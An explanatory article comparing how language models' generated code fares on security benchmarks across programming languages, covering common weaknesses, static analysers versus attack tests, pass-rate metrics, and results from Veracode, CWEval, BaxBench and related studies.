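# How programming language and training data affect the security of code written by language models

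## What does it mean for generated code to be insecure, and how is it measured?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write a growing share of the world's software, and some of it is insecure. Insecure code can work normally until someone gives it hostile input that makes it leak data, corrupt records or give an attacker control of the machine. How often models write insecure code depends on the model and the task. It also seems to depend on the programming language, though researchers disagree about how much and why. The two explanations with the most support are the code that models learn from and the safe or unsafe ways to do a task that each language and its libraries (collections of ready-made code) offer.

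A language model learns to write code from a training corpus, a very large collection of text and source code. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Post-training covers everything later, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. To write a function, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a decoding algorithm picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Next-token prediction does not distinguish safe code from unsafe code, and a habit that is common in the corpus tends to be a likely continuation. The model also writes in one direction, and Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, points out that nobody can judge a whole program when only part of it has been written, because a line that accepts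 untrusted text may be harmless if a later line cleans the text up.

Developers rarely mention security when they ask a model for code. They might ask for a function that looks up a user without saying that it should withstand an attack. Researchers usually write their test prompts the same way. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 small programming tasks in five languages. CWEval has one set of prompts with a request for secure code and one without, and they used the set without it because it reflects ordinary use.

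### Seven common weaknesses

Security researchers sort mistakes by type, using the standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each type of mistake in it is called a weakness and has a number. A vulnerability, by contrast, is a flaw in a particular program that an attacker can exploit. Seven weaknesses, or families of them, turn up repeatedly in tests of generated code.

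| Weakness | The mistake | The usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | The program pastes outside input into a database command, and the database executes part of the input | Send the input separately, as a parameter |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | Raw input goes into a web page, and a visitor's browser runs it as a script | Escape the characters that have a meaning in HTML |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | Input goes into a log with its line breaks intact, so an attacker can forge entries | Remove or encode the line breaks |
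| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | The code relies on a broken or risky algorithm, such as DES | Call a current algorithm, such as AES, in a safe mode |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | Input such as `../../secrets.txt` selects a file outside the intended folder | Resolve the full path and refuse it if it leaves the folder |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | The program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, in a format that can carry executable code | Use a data-only format such as JSON, or a safe loader |
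| Memory errors (such as CWE-125, out-of-bounds read) | The program reads or writes past the end of a buffer, typically in C or C++ | Check the position against the buffer's size first |

Five of the seven (all but weak cryptography and memory errors) result from misplaced trust in something that came from outside. The repairs are small, and the model is often a single line away from safe code. Livshits notes that most of the fixes in PatchDB, a collection of security patches, are only one or two lines long.

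SQL injection shows how little separates the two. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and GCVE's *CWE 89*, a public copy of MITRE's entry, describes input that ends up "interpreted as SQL instead of ordinary user data". Here is a Python function that looks up a user by joining strings together:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
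    return conn.execute(query).fetchall()
```

And here is the same function with a parameterised query, in which a question mark holds the place of the input:

```python
def find_user(conn, name):
    query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
    return conn.execute(query, (name,)).fetchall()
```

Suppose the table holds two users, alice and bob. An ordinary functional test calls `find_user(conn, "alice")` and checks that Alice's row comes back. Both versions pass. Now let the caller supply the name `' OR '1'='1`. The first version sends the database this command:

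```sql
SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

The condition holds for every row, so the function returns the whole table. The second version looks for a user with that peculiar name, finds none and returns an empty list. (A tester who happened to try the name O'Brien would have noticed something, since the apostrophe breaks the first version's command. But nothing in the task prompts anyone to try an apostrophe.)

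### Reading the code or running it

Researchers have two main ways to catch the first version. One is static analysis, which searches the code for insecure patterns without running it. Bandit, a free analyser for Python, turns the program into a syntax tree and checks the tree for risky calls. Semgrep matches code against written patterns. CodeQL, from GitHub, can also trace data through a program, for instance from a web form to a database command. These tools are fast and need little computing power, and some can analyse fragments of code. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector built for Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark. Its 189 rules cover 50 weaknesses in eight languages, and it is designed to work even on code that does not parse. This range of code and weaknesses is very hard to cover by any other method.

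A security test instead runs the code on an attack input, such as `' OR '1'='1`, and checks what happens. For unsafe deserialization, *Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) describes a test in which the function must parse valid JSON and reject a malicious payload in pickle, a Python format that can carry executable code. The test is part of CodeSecEval, a set of 255 Python tasks with an average of 3.63 functional tests and 4.66 security tests each. CWEval also uses security tests, so code that looks suspicious fails only if it misbehaves under attack. In BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, the tests attack a running server.

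Security tests also have limits. Someone has to write one for every task, which keeps the benchmarks small. CWEval, for example, covers several weaknesses with only one or two tasks each. A test also covers only the attack its author thought of, so passing is weaker evidence that code is secure than failing is that it's insecure. Some weaknesses are better suited to static analysis. If a program encrypts data with an outdated algorithm, its output looks correct, but static analysis can find the algorithm's name in the source code.

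Still, static analysers miss many weaknesses. In *SecurityEval Dataset*, Siddiq and Santos (2022) gave GitHub Copilot 130 Python prompts, each built around one weakness. They inspected the output by hand and found the targeted weakness in 96 samples (73.84%). CodeQL flagged it in 24 (18.46%) and Bandit in 14 (10.77%). CodeQL caught at most a quarter of the insecure samples, even though 36 of the prompts came from examples in its own documentation. The comparison is a little unfair to the tools, because Siddiq and Santos counted an alarm only when its CWE number matched the prompt's. The 73.84% figure also isn't an estimate of how often Copilot erred in daily use, since they had written or selected every prompt to invite a mistake.

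Bhatt and colleagues report far better results for their own detector. They labelled 50 model completions per language by hand and found that the detector flagged 79% of the insecure samples (its recall) and that 96% of the samples it flagged were insecure (its precision).

Recall was 79% in one study and at most 25% in another, probably mostly because the researchers chose their tasks differently. Bhatt and colleagues ran their detector over open-source code and turned what it flagged into prompts, so their tasks lean towards mistakes for which the detector already has a rule. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit on working Python programs by three models and found that recall varied greatly between sets of tasks. On RiskyPy, whose makers kept a task only if an analyser flagged a trial solution, recall was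 between 80.0% and 93.8%. On SecEvalPlus, a part of CodeSecEval with many weaknesses that have no telltale pattern, it was between 4.2% and 5.6%. On BaxBench, it was 32.4% for the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

The analysers' alarms were unreliable despite their high recall. On RiskyPy, the analysers flagged between 75.5% and 89.6% of all working programs, so a flagged program was hardly more likely to be insecure than a working program picked at random. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 47.6% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs.

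A language model judged security on RiskyPy. To check its judgments, two software engineers independently labelled 50 programs as secure or not, and they agreed on only 33. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers had to decide only whether a sample contained one named weakness, and their agreement was close to perfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Asking whether code contains a specific weakness, such as CWE-89, is much better than asking whether it is secure, which is vague even for experts. However, a sample can pass the narrower test while containing some other weakness.

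Firouzi and Ghafari also found that an analyser can get the total right and the individual samples wrong. They hand-labelled 1,080 programs by OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged 61% of them secure; Semgrep passed 60%. The totals nearly matched because Semgrep's errors cancelled out. Its recall was 0.54 and its precision 0.52, which works out at roughly 200 missed weaknesses and 200 false alarms. CodeQL, with a recall of 0.34, passed 80%. The model had criticised and revised its own code before these tests, so the 39% judged insecure is not the rate for its unrevised code. The choice of tool alone can change a score by 35 percentage points. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) ran three analysers over the same GPT-4o programs, and CodeQL passed 99%, Bandit 75% and Bearer 64%.

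A file can be insecure even if static analysis tools find nothing wrong with it. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) tested 654 Python files in which neither Bandit nor Semgrep had found anything. One AI agent proposed possible weaknesses, and another attacked them in a sealed environment. The attacks succeeded fully or partly against 95 files, or 14.53%. The files came from security datasets, where flaws are common by design, so the rate for everyday code may well be lower.

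Comparisons between languages can also mislead because an analyser needs separate rules for each language, and the rules may not be equally good. Suppose that half of the samples in each of two languages are insecure, and that the analyser catches 80% of the insecure samples in the first language and 40% in the second, with no false alarms. It will pass 60% of all samples in the first language and 80% in the second, so the second will look safer even though both are equally insecure. This is why Bhatt and colleagues computed precision and recall for each language as well as overall, and why a ranking of languages is more convincing when security tests reproduce it.

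### The rates and a worked example

The simplest score is the security pass rate, the share of generated samples in which the checker finds no targeted weakness. In tests by the security company Veracode, generated Java scores far below Python, C# and JavaScript on this measure. The pass rate includes samples that pass the security check whether or not the code works, but benchmarks that also run functional tests can separate working samples from broken ones.

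Take one task and 100 samples from one model. Of these, 80 pass the functional tests, and 48 of the 80 pass the security test too. Then:

- The functional rate is 80/100 = 0.80.
- The functional-and-secure rate is 48/100 = 0.48.
- The gap between them is 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32. It is the share of all samples that work but are insecure.
- The conditional vulnerability rate is 32/80 = 0.40. It is the share of *working* samples that are insecure.

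The gap can shrink while the conditional vulnerability rate stays the same, which matters when comparing languages. Suppose the same model produces working code less often in another language, where only 40 samples work and 24 of those are secure. The gap halves to 0.16, but the conditional vulnerability rate is 16/40, still 0.40. A developer who keeps only working code is just as likely to keep a vulnerable sample as in the first language.

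De Moura and colleagues use a slightly more general form, which allows for several attempts. If a model produces $n$ samples for a task and $p$ of them pass the functional tests, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly drawn samples passes is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-p}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the chance of drawing $k$ failures. Averaging the formula over all tasks gives func@k. Replacing $p$ with $b$, the number of samples that are both functional and secure, gives func-sec@k, and the gap is the difference between the two. With $k = 1$, the formula reduces to $p/n$ and $b/n$, the plain rates in the example. With $k = 50$, both values in the example are practically 1 and the gap disappears, because 50 draws almost surely include one of the 48 samples that are both functional and secure. A gap at $k = 50$ therefore indicates tasks for which the model hardly ever produces a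 secure solution, while $k = 1$ is closer to what happens when someone accepts the first answer.

Both the gap and the conditional vulnerability rate depend on functional tests, and many benchmarks have none. Imagine a model that answers every request for `find_user` with a function that just returns an empty list. An analyser has nothing to flag. The stub even survives the attack with `' OR '1'='1`, since an empty list is the right response to it. Its security pass rate is a perfect 1.00, and its functional-and-secure rate is 0. (The conditional vulnerability rate would be 0/0, so it has no value.)

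Bhatt and colleagues anticipated this problem and added a quality score, but it measures how closely the output matches the text of the original code, not whether it runs. They found that models with higher quality scores tended to do worse on security, and suggest that models that learn better also pick up more insecure coding practices from their training data. That may be true, but a pass rate that ignores whether code works could produce the same pattern on its own, because weaker models write more code that is too broken to contain a recognisable mistake.

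This problem affects methods that try to make models safer. Dai and colleagues re-examined four of them. They inspected by hand the DeepSeek-Coder programs that originally worked but were insecure, and afterwards were rated secure but no longer worked. In 60% to 92% of these cases, depending on the method, the insecure code was just missing from the new program. One of the methods, PromSec, repeatedly rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds no more problems. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it raised the share of programs that passed Bandit from 75% to 85%, but the share that passed all functional tests fell from 51% to 32%. The share that both worked and passed all three analysers fell from 32% to 24%.

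## How much worse is generated Java in Veracode's tests?

In Veracode's tests, generated Java passes the security check about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% for generated Python, C# and JavaScript. The company has run five rounds since July 2025 on more than 100 models, and Java came last in every round with a published Java score. Each model gets only 20 tasks per language, so the gap is about six tasks per model. With so few tasks, it matters how Veracode wrote them and judged the answers.

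### The 80 tasks

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) covers four languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection, weak cryptography, log injection and cross-site scripting (listed as CWE-80, a narrower entry than CWE-79). Veracode wrote five tasks for each combination of language and weakness, for a total of 80.

Each task is a single function in which Veracode replaced part of the code with a comment describing what the missing part should do. In one Python example, the function opens a database, and the comment specifies a query for every column of the users table where the id matches the one supplied. The model can write the query by joining strings or by using parameters. The prompt contains only the function and an instruction to fill in the missing code, with no mention of security. Veracode deliberately left out surrounding code because a model that sees existing database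 queries will probably copy their style, whether or not it is safe.

Veracode compiles the completed function if the language requires it and runs its own static analyser on the result. It chose these four weaknesses partly because it considers the analyser very accurate on them, so it did not check the analyser's output by hand. The analyser traces data from one function to another, but it ignores the order of statements and which branch of the program runs. Veracode considers that good enough for these weaknesses.

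Veracode sells this analyser, and its press release for the first round, *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), ends by recommending the company's products. Veracode therefore has a commercial reason to find a lot of insecure code, but no obvious reason to make Java look worse than Python. Its commercial interest is more of a reason to doubt the overall level of the scores than the order of the languages.

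Two other features of the design matter more for comparing languages. First, the analyser's rules may be stricter for Java than for Python, and Veracode's report doesn't give the precision and recall figures by language that would settle this. Second, the number of tasks is small. Veracode designed them separately for each combination, and nothing in its description suggests that the Java tasks are translations of the Python ones. A few unusually hard Java tasks would lower every model's Java score, and testing more models wouldn't help because they would all face the same 20 tasks.

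Veracode also ran no functional tests, so a function that does nothing could pass as secure. The company checked a small part of the output by hand and found such cases were extremely rare.

### Java's score over five rounds

Veracode has published some results as failure rates and others as pass rates, which are easy to mix up. In July 2025, the three languages other than Java had failure rates between 38% and 45%. TechRadar's *Why LLMs are plateauing* reports those figures as pass rates, alongside a pass rate of under 30% for Java. This error makes a gap of about 30 points look like 10 or 15.

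All figures in the table are pass rates. For October 2025, Veracode (2025) described the changes by language without giving numbers. The spring figures are from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). For July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives figures for only the best and worst languages. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results Veracode published on 29 October 2026, with a range for the three languages other than Java.

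| Round | Python | C# | JavaScript | Java | Headline average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 61.7% | 55.3% | 57.3% | 28.5% | 55% |
| October 2025 | flat | up | flat | up | – |
| Spring 2026 | 62% | 58% | 57% | 29% | 55% |
| July 2026 | 63% | – | – | 30% | 56% |
| October 2026 | 57–64% | 57–64% | 57–64% | 31% | 62% |

Java's score rose 2.5 points in fifteen months. Each task is worth five points, so the average model now passes half a Java task more than it did at the start. Veracode has described this slow rise in different ways. In October 2025 it found newer models "noticeably better" at secure Java, in spring 2026 it called Java's score "stubbornly low", and in July 2026 it said Java was the only language with a clear and consistent upward trend.

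However, Java isn't catching up with the best language. It trailed by 33 points in July 2025, spring 2026, July 2026 and October 2026. Python's average rose about as much as Java's over the first year. Veracode may see a clearer trend in Java because it fitted lines to individual models' scores by release date, at least in its 2025 report, and those lines can show a different trend from the average scores in each round.

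### Java also fails where other languages do well

Results differ even more between weaknesses than between languages. The July 2026 figures here are from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the October 2026 figures are from Vonk.

| Round | Weak cryptography | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Log injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 85.6% | 80.4% | 13.5% | 12.0% |
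| October 2025 | over 85% | slightly up | under 14% | about 12% |
| Spring 2026 | 86% | 82% | 15% | 13% |
| July 2026 | 87% | 83% | 15% | 12% |
| October 2026 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 18% | 12.6% |

Veracode explains the split by what the model needs to know. A parameterised query is always the right choice, whether or not the input is dangerous, and so is a current encryption algorithm. To prevent cross-site scripting or log injection, the model has to work out which variables hold text from outside, and a single function often doesn't show that. The low scores on these two weaknesses therefore reflect missing context as well as bad habits. (A cautious model could still clean every variable that reaches a web page or a log.)

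A model that passed all 40 tasks on SQL injection and cryptography and failed the other 40 would score 50%. In July 2026, six of the eleven models scored between 50% and 53%. The score for Java is about 30%, far below that range.

It would be natural to guess that Java does badly because of the two hard weaknesses. The design makes it possible to check this with some arithmetic. Each model faces five Java tasks per weakness, so Java's score should be the plain average of its four pass rates. Call them $s$ for SQL injection, $c$ for cryptography, $x$ for cross-site scripting and $l$ for log injection. In spring 2026 the average was 29%:

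$$\frac{s + c + x + l}{4} = 29, \quad\text{so}\quad s + c = 116 - x - l.$$

Pass rates can't be negative, so $s + c$ is at most 116, and Java's pass rates on SQL injection and cryptography average at most 58%. The average across all four languages is (82 + 86)/2 = 84%. Java is therefore at least 26 points below the overall average on the two easy weaknesses, and the gap is that small only if Java fails every task on the hard ones. If Java instead matches the overall averages of 15% and 13% on the hard weaknesses, its average on the easy ones is (116 − 28)/2 = 44%.

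Cross-site scripting and log injection, the two hard weaknesses, can explain only about 9 points of the other languages' 30-point lead over Java (59% against 29%). Suppose again that Java scores zero on both. The other three languages must then average 20% on cross-site scripting and 17.3% on log injection to produce the overall averages of 15% and 13%. Averaged over the four weaknesses, this adds (20 + 17.3)/4, or about 9 points, to their lead. At least roughly 20 points must therefore come from SQL injection and cryptography.

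Veracode also reports that many models do much worse on Java even for SQL injection. It suspects the cause is old, insecure Java code in the training data, though its tests did not cover training data.

### The averages don't add up

This arithmetic assumes that all tasks count equally, but if they did, Veracode's averages should match, and they don't. In spring 2026, the four language scores average (62 + 58 + 57 + 29)/4 = 51.5%, the four weakness scores average (82 + 86 + 15 + 13)/4 = 49%, and the headline score was 55%. With five tasks in every combination, all three should be equal because they are averages of the same 80 tasks. Rounding could shift each by at most half a point.

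The mismatch existed from the beginning, as the more exact scores for July 2025 average 50.7% by language and 47.9% by weakness, while the headline was 55%. By October 2026 it had grown. Vonk calculated averages of 52.9% by language and 50.4% by weakness, while the scores of the 18 models averaged 62.1%, close to the headline of 62%.

There are several possible reasons:

- Veracode doesn't analyse code that fails to compile. If the Java samples fail to compile more often, for example, they count for less in the total. Early models produced valid code only about half the time, but recent ones manage it in more than 95% of cases, so the effect should now be small.
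- The charts in the 2025 report leave out groups of results in which no more than half of the code was valid. A model might then count towards the Python average but not the Java average.
- The headline and the breakdowns may cover different models, for instance only the newest models in one case and every model since 2023 in the other.
- The tasks may carry unequal weights, or their number per category may have changed. Vonk points out that Veracode's announcements in October 2026 did not give the number of tasks per language or weakness.

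In its July 2026 figures, Veracode reported an average of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models, but a headline figure of 56%. Unequal weights alone can't explain the difference, because any weighted average of the two groups would fall between 51% and 52%. Either some models belong to neither group, or the averages are based on different results.

The unexplained differences between Veracode's averages are too small to account for Java's low score. The language and weakness averages differ from each other by about 3 points and from the spring headline figure by up to 6, while Java trails by 26 points on the easy weaknesses. But Java's rise from 29% to 31% is smaller than the unexplained differences, so it is weak evidence of progress.

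### A different set of models each time

Trends are also hard to read because the set of tested models changes. Veracode tested more than 100 models for its first report, 11 in July 2026 and 18 in October 2026, so the average can rise even if no model has improved.

In its October 2025 update, Veracode listed the scores of 20 models, which average 56.6%. The four highest scores, between 65% and 72%, all came from OpenAI reasoning models. Without them, the average is 53.8%. Adding or removing a few strong models can therefore move the average by almost 3 points, more than Java's score rose in fifteen months.

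The headline figure rose from 56% to 62% between July and October 2026, and Vonk suspects that part of the rise came from adding newer, stronger models to the list. The breakdown by weakness gives this some support, since its average rose by only about one point, mostly because cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Veracode (2026) presented this as breaking a "previous high of 68%", but that was only the best score of July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had already reached 72% in October 2025, as Veracode recalled in *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). The record therefore rose by one point in a year, which is less than one task out of 80.

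Following one developer's models over time is more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later. That improvement, about 19 tasks, is much too large to come from the choice of models. OpenAI had less room to improve, and went from 70% with GPT-5 to 73% with GPT-6-Sol.

But a model's overall pass rate can rise without its Java getting safer. *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model*, published by Veracode in August 2026, compares two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall pass rate rose from 68% to 70%, and Python rose from 70% to 85%. JavaScript did not change, and neither C# nor Java improved. The newer model passed three more Python tasks but only about two more tasks overall, so it must have passed about one fewer in C# and Java combined. Even the Python gain could be partly luck,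 because a model can give different answers to the same prompt and Veracode doesn't mention repeated runs in its description of its method.

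## Do other benchmarks rank the languages the same way?

Other benchmarks rank the languages differently. C does worst on one benchmark, where Go is also among the weaker languages, but on another Go does best and JavaScript worst. Java is missing from CWEval and BaxBench, the two benchmarks here that test code by running attacks against it, so they can't be used to confirm Java's low score in Veracode's tests, which rely on static analysis.

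### C does worst on CWEval

The largest comparison is by de Moura and colleagues, who had 32 models attempt each of CWEval's 119 tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs. The tasks cover 31 weaknesses in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. For each task, the model sees the first line of a function, a comment describing what it should do and the libraries it may use, and writes the rest. The models come from seven families, with three successive versions of each. OpenAI's and Google's models are proprietary, while Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax publish their models' weights, so anyone can run them. The models date from February 2024 to August 2026.

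The ranking uses the conditional vulnerability rate, which counts only working samples. C has the highest average rate, followed by Go and C++, then JavaScript and Python. C is the worst language for 27 of the 32 models.

C still came last when De Moura and colleagues repeated the comparison using just the 15 weaknesses that all five languages share, so it doesn't rank last only because its tasks cover different weaknesses. It ranks last because of mistakes that programmers can also make in other languages, not because of memory errors, the classic problem of C. The ranking leaves out CWEval's separate group of C tasks for memory safety, and every model had its lowest vulnerability rate on that group.

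For individual weaknesses, the order can be completely different:

- When a program has to verify a cryptographic signature (CWE-347), the rate is 0.73 in Go and 0.71 in C, but only 0.04 in Python.
- For unsafe deserialization, which CWEval tests only in Python and JavaScript, it is 0.80 in Python and 0.00 in JavaScript.
- Eval injection (CWE-95), in which a program executes outside input as code, also has tasks only in these two languages, and there JavaScript is worse.
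- Path traversal is clearly rarest in Go.
- Log injection is close to the maximum in every language, as is HTTP response splitting (CWE-113), a similar mistake with line breaks in web headers.

The differences come largely from what the prompt or each language's libraries make easy. Python is one of the two safest languages on average, but four out of five of its working deserialization samples are insecure.

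### Newer models improve least in C

In every model family, the newest flagship produces code that is both functional and secure more often than the first one did. The gap between functional code and code that is also secure narrows only if security improves faster than functionality. OpenAI's flagships narrowed it from 0.30 to 0.13 on single attempts. Security improved even more in Google's flagships, but their share of working samples rose about as much as security did, from 0.69 to 0.94, and the newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still has a gap of 0.28.

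In four of the seven families (Google, Qwen, Z.ai and MiniMax), C's vulnerability rate fell by less than that of any other language, so the gap between C and the others grew. The weaknesses that persisted were path traversal and cross-site scripting. Google's smaller Flash models almost stopped introducing cross-site scripting in Go and Python, but every working C sample that Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote for these tasks was still vulnerable.

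OpenAI's models are the exception. Their C code improved more than their code in any other language, and the newest ones show smaller differences between languages than the newest models of any other family. De Moura and colleagues don't establish why, but every model was given the same tasks in the same languages, so C's disadvantage depends partly on the model.

These results could exaggerate the improvement, because CWEval is older than most of the models and its tasks may be in their training data. That probably doesn't explain why C lags behind, since the C solutions would have leaked along with the rest. The ranking also depends partly on using C to build web pages. Few developers do this, so a high rate of cross-site scripting in C matters less in practice than the same rate in JavaScript would.

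### The same tasks, but little difference between languages

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026) used the same 119 tasks and concluded that the programming language was "not a primary discriminator of the observed trends". It tested four successive versions each of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's Llama, with ten samples per task from each version, for a total of 14,280.

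The two studies mostly answer different questions, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Cannavale and colleagues asked whether one language, such as C with its memory errors, accounted for the whole gap between functionality and security. They found that security lagged behind functionality in all five languages. This finding concerns change over time, and a language can follow the same trend as the others while being less secure throughout. De Moura and colleagues also found that each family's gap develops similarly across languages, although C became even more vulnerable relative to the other languages in four families.

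The main measure used by Cannavale and colleagues also makes languages look more alike. It is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task is both secure and working, and they drew exactly ten samples per task. A language with one secure, working solution out of ten therefore scores the same on that task as a language with ten.

They also compared languages by the gap, which depends on how much of the code works. Llama 4, for example, had a narrower gap in C than in Python, which may be because its C is safer or because it produced fewer working C programs.

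Finally, an average over all weaknesses can hide large and opposite changes. In the GPT family, the conditional vulnerability rate for cross-site scripting fell from 1.00 with GPT-4 Turbo to 0.00 with GPT-5.2. For out-of-bounds reads, a memory error typical of C and C++, it rose from 0.00 to 1.00. Cannavale and colleagues attribute the rise to newer models attempting more complicated low-level code. GPT-5.2's overall gap was still much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo's, and someone who looked only at that figure would miss that the newer model had become worse at a serious weakness. (With so few tasks per weakness, such rates are shaky.)

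### JavaScript does worst in a comparison that includes Java

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. The researchers took ten unfinished Python programs, mostly small web applications, each built around one weakness, and translated them by hand into the other three languages. This makes the tasks more comparable than separately written ones. Five models completed each version ten times, producing 2,000 samples before any attempt to make the code safer.

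The researchers searched the samples with CodeQL and counted a sample as insecure if it contained any weakness, including ones the task was not about. The table shows the share of insecure samples, so lower is better. The averages in the last row are calculated from the figures above them.

| Model | JavaScript | Java | Python | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83% | 76% | 77% | 59% |
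| o4-mini | 89% | 73% | 52% | 43% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 84% | 73% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 70% | 63% | 40% |
| Average | 87% | 76% | 68% | 49% |

The order is the same for four of the five models. The exception is Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose Java and Python results differ by only one point. On average, 24% of the Java samples were free of detected weaknesses, close to the roughly 30% in Veracode's tests. The JavaScript results differ much more, at 13% in this study and about 57% in Veracode's.

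Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the benchmarks count as a weakness. In JavaScript, 44.3% of the findings were a form of improper input validation (CWE-20) in which outside data reaches another piece of software unchecked, and 18.6% were missing limits on how often someone can send a request (CWE-770). In Java, the same input validation weakness made up 42.7% of the findings. In Python, six other weaknesses made up 85.9% of the findings, so these two made up at most 14.1%.

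The examples that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues print suggest that the checker was stricter with JavaScript and Java than with Python. A JavaScript login function and a Java function that deletes a newsletter subscriber both send an outside value to the database as a parameter, and the researchers mark that line as CWE-20 in both. A Python function that registers a new user does the same with a value from a web form, but the researchers don't mark that line. They also mark the JavaScript function for having no limit on requests, but not the Python function, where no such limit appears either.

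These are only three samples, and all three contain other weaknesses, such as a password written into the code, so they would count as insecure anyway. But if the same thing happened in samples with no other problem, it would make JavaScript and Java look worse than Python for identical code. The first author checked every sample by hand, and two outside reviewers mostly agreed with his judgments on a subset of 96. These checks help prevent false alarms, but they don't guarantee that he applied the same standard to every language.

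In Go, by contrast, CodeQL missed some insecure code, so the researchers wrote a script that searched for path traversal, weak hashing and unsafe deserialization. Go still had the fewest insecure samples. Some of Go's advantage could come from code that doesn't work, since the shares include broken samples. DeepSeek's Go samples passed only 66.67% of their functional tests, compared with over 96% for GPT-5's Python and JavaScript samples.

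### Whole web applications

*BaxBench* (2025) tests how models write the server side of web applications in Python, JavaScript, Go, PHP, Ruby and Rust. The model has to write each of 28 applications in 14 web frameworks, which are ready-made foundations for building a server, for a total of 392 tasks. For one application, a calculator, a functional test sends `3 + 4 - 2` and checks that the answer is 5. One attack sends `10**10**10`, which is so large that trying to compute it could freeze the server, and another sends a command to see whether the server executes it.

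This design has a big advantage over the others for comparing languages. Each application has the same specification in every framework, and the tests communicate with the finished server over the network, so the same tests can be used for every language. The comparison also doesn't depend on an analyser, which might have better rules for one language than for another.

The 11 models in the paper, all from early 2025 or before, did better with the Python and JavaScript frameworks than with Actix, a Rust framework, and Lumen, a PHP one. Rust's protections against memory errors don't stop a server from executing whatever a visitor types into a calculator. Rust and PHP each appear with only one framework, so the effect of the language can't be separated from that of the framework. The results may depend more on how well the models knew Actix and Lumen than on the languages themselves. Newer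 models have since replaced these, and the ranking may have changed too.

According to de Moura and colleagues, the attacks succeeded against around half of the applications that passed the functional tests. So BaxBench shows that the models did better with Python and JavaScript, not that the servers they wrote in those languages are safe.

### Studies without a clear ranking

Kharma and colleagues (2025) compared Python, Java, C and C++ and found different kinds of mistakes in each. In Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues' summary, C and C++ code more often mishandled memory, while Python and Java code was more prone to cryptographic and web weaknesses. These results alone don't rank the languages, because the order would depend on how many of a test's tasks involved memory and how many involved cryptography. Livshits cites the same study as evidence that the choice of library matters as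 well as the language.

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, mainly in C and Python, and found weaknesses in about 40% of the programs. Fu and colleagues later examined code by Copilot and two similar assistants and found weaknesses in nearly 30% of the Python snippets and about 25% of the JavaScript snippets. By that measure, JavaScript was slightly more secure than Python, whereas Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found it far less secure.

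Comparing studies that each cover only one language doesn't show which language is safer. De Moura and colleagues mention two such studies. Tihanyi and colleagues used formal verification, which analyses a program mathematically, on 331,000 C programs written by nine models and found at least 62.07% vulnerable. Toth and colleagues looked for exploitable vulnerabilities in 2,500 PHP websites written by GPT-4 and found them in at least 11.16%. These figures make PHP look more than five times as safe as C, but the studies used different programs, models and definitions of a vulnerability. In BaxBench, a PHP framework was among the worst.

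The table collects the studies that compare several languages with the same method.

| Study | Languages | Tasks and models | What counts as insecure | From least to most secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | Python, C#, JavaScript, Java | 80 functions, over 100 models | One targeted weakness, found by static analysis | Java, then the other three close together |
| de Moura and colleagues | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | 119 functions, 32 models | Working code that fails a security test | C, then Go and C++, then JavaScript and Python |
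| Cannavale and colleagues | Same | Same functions, 12 models | Same, but usually the best of ten attempts | No consistent order |
| Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues | Python, JavaScript, Java, Go | 10 programs per language, 5 models | Any weakness, found by static analysis | JavaScript, Java, Python, Go |
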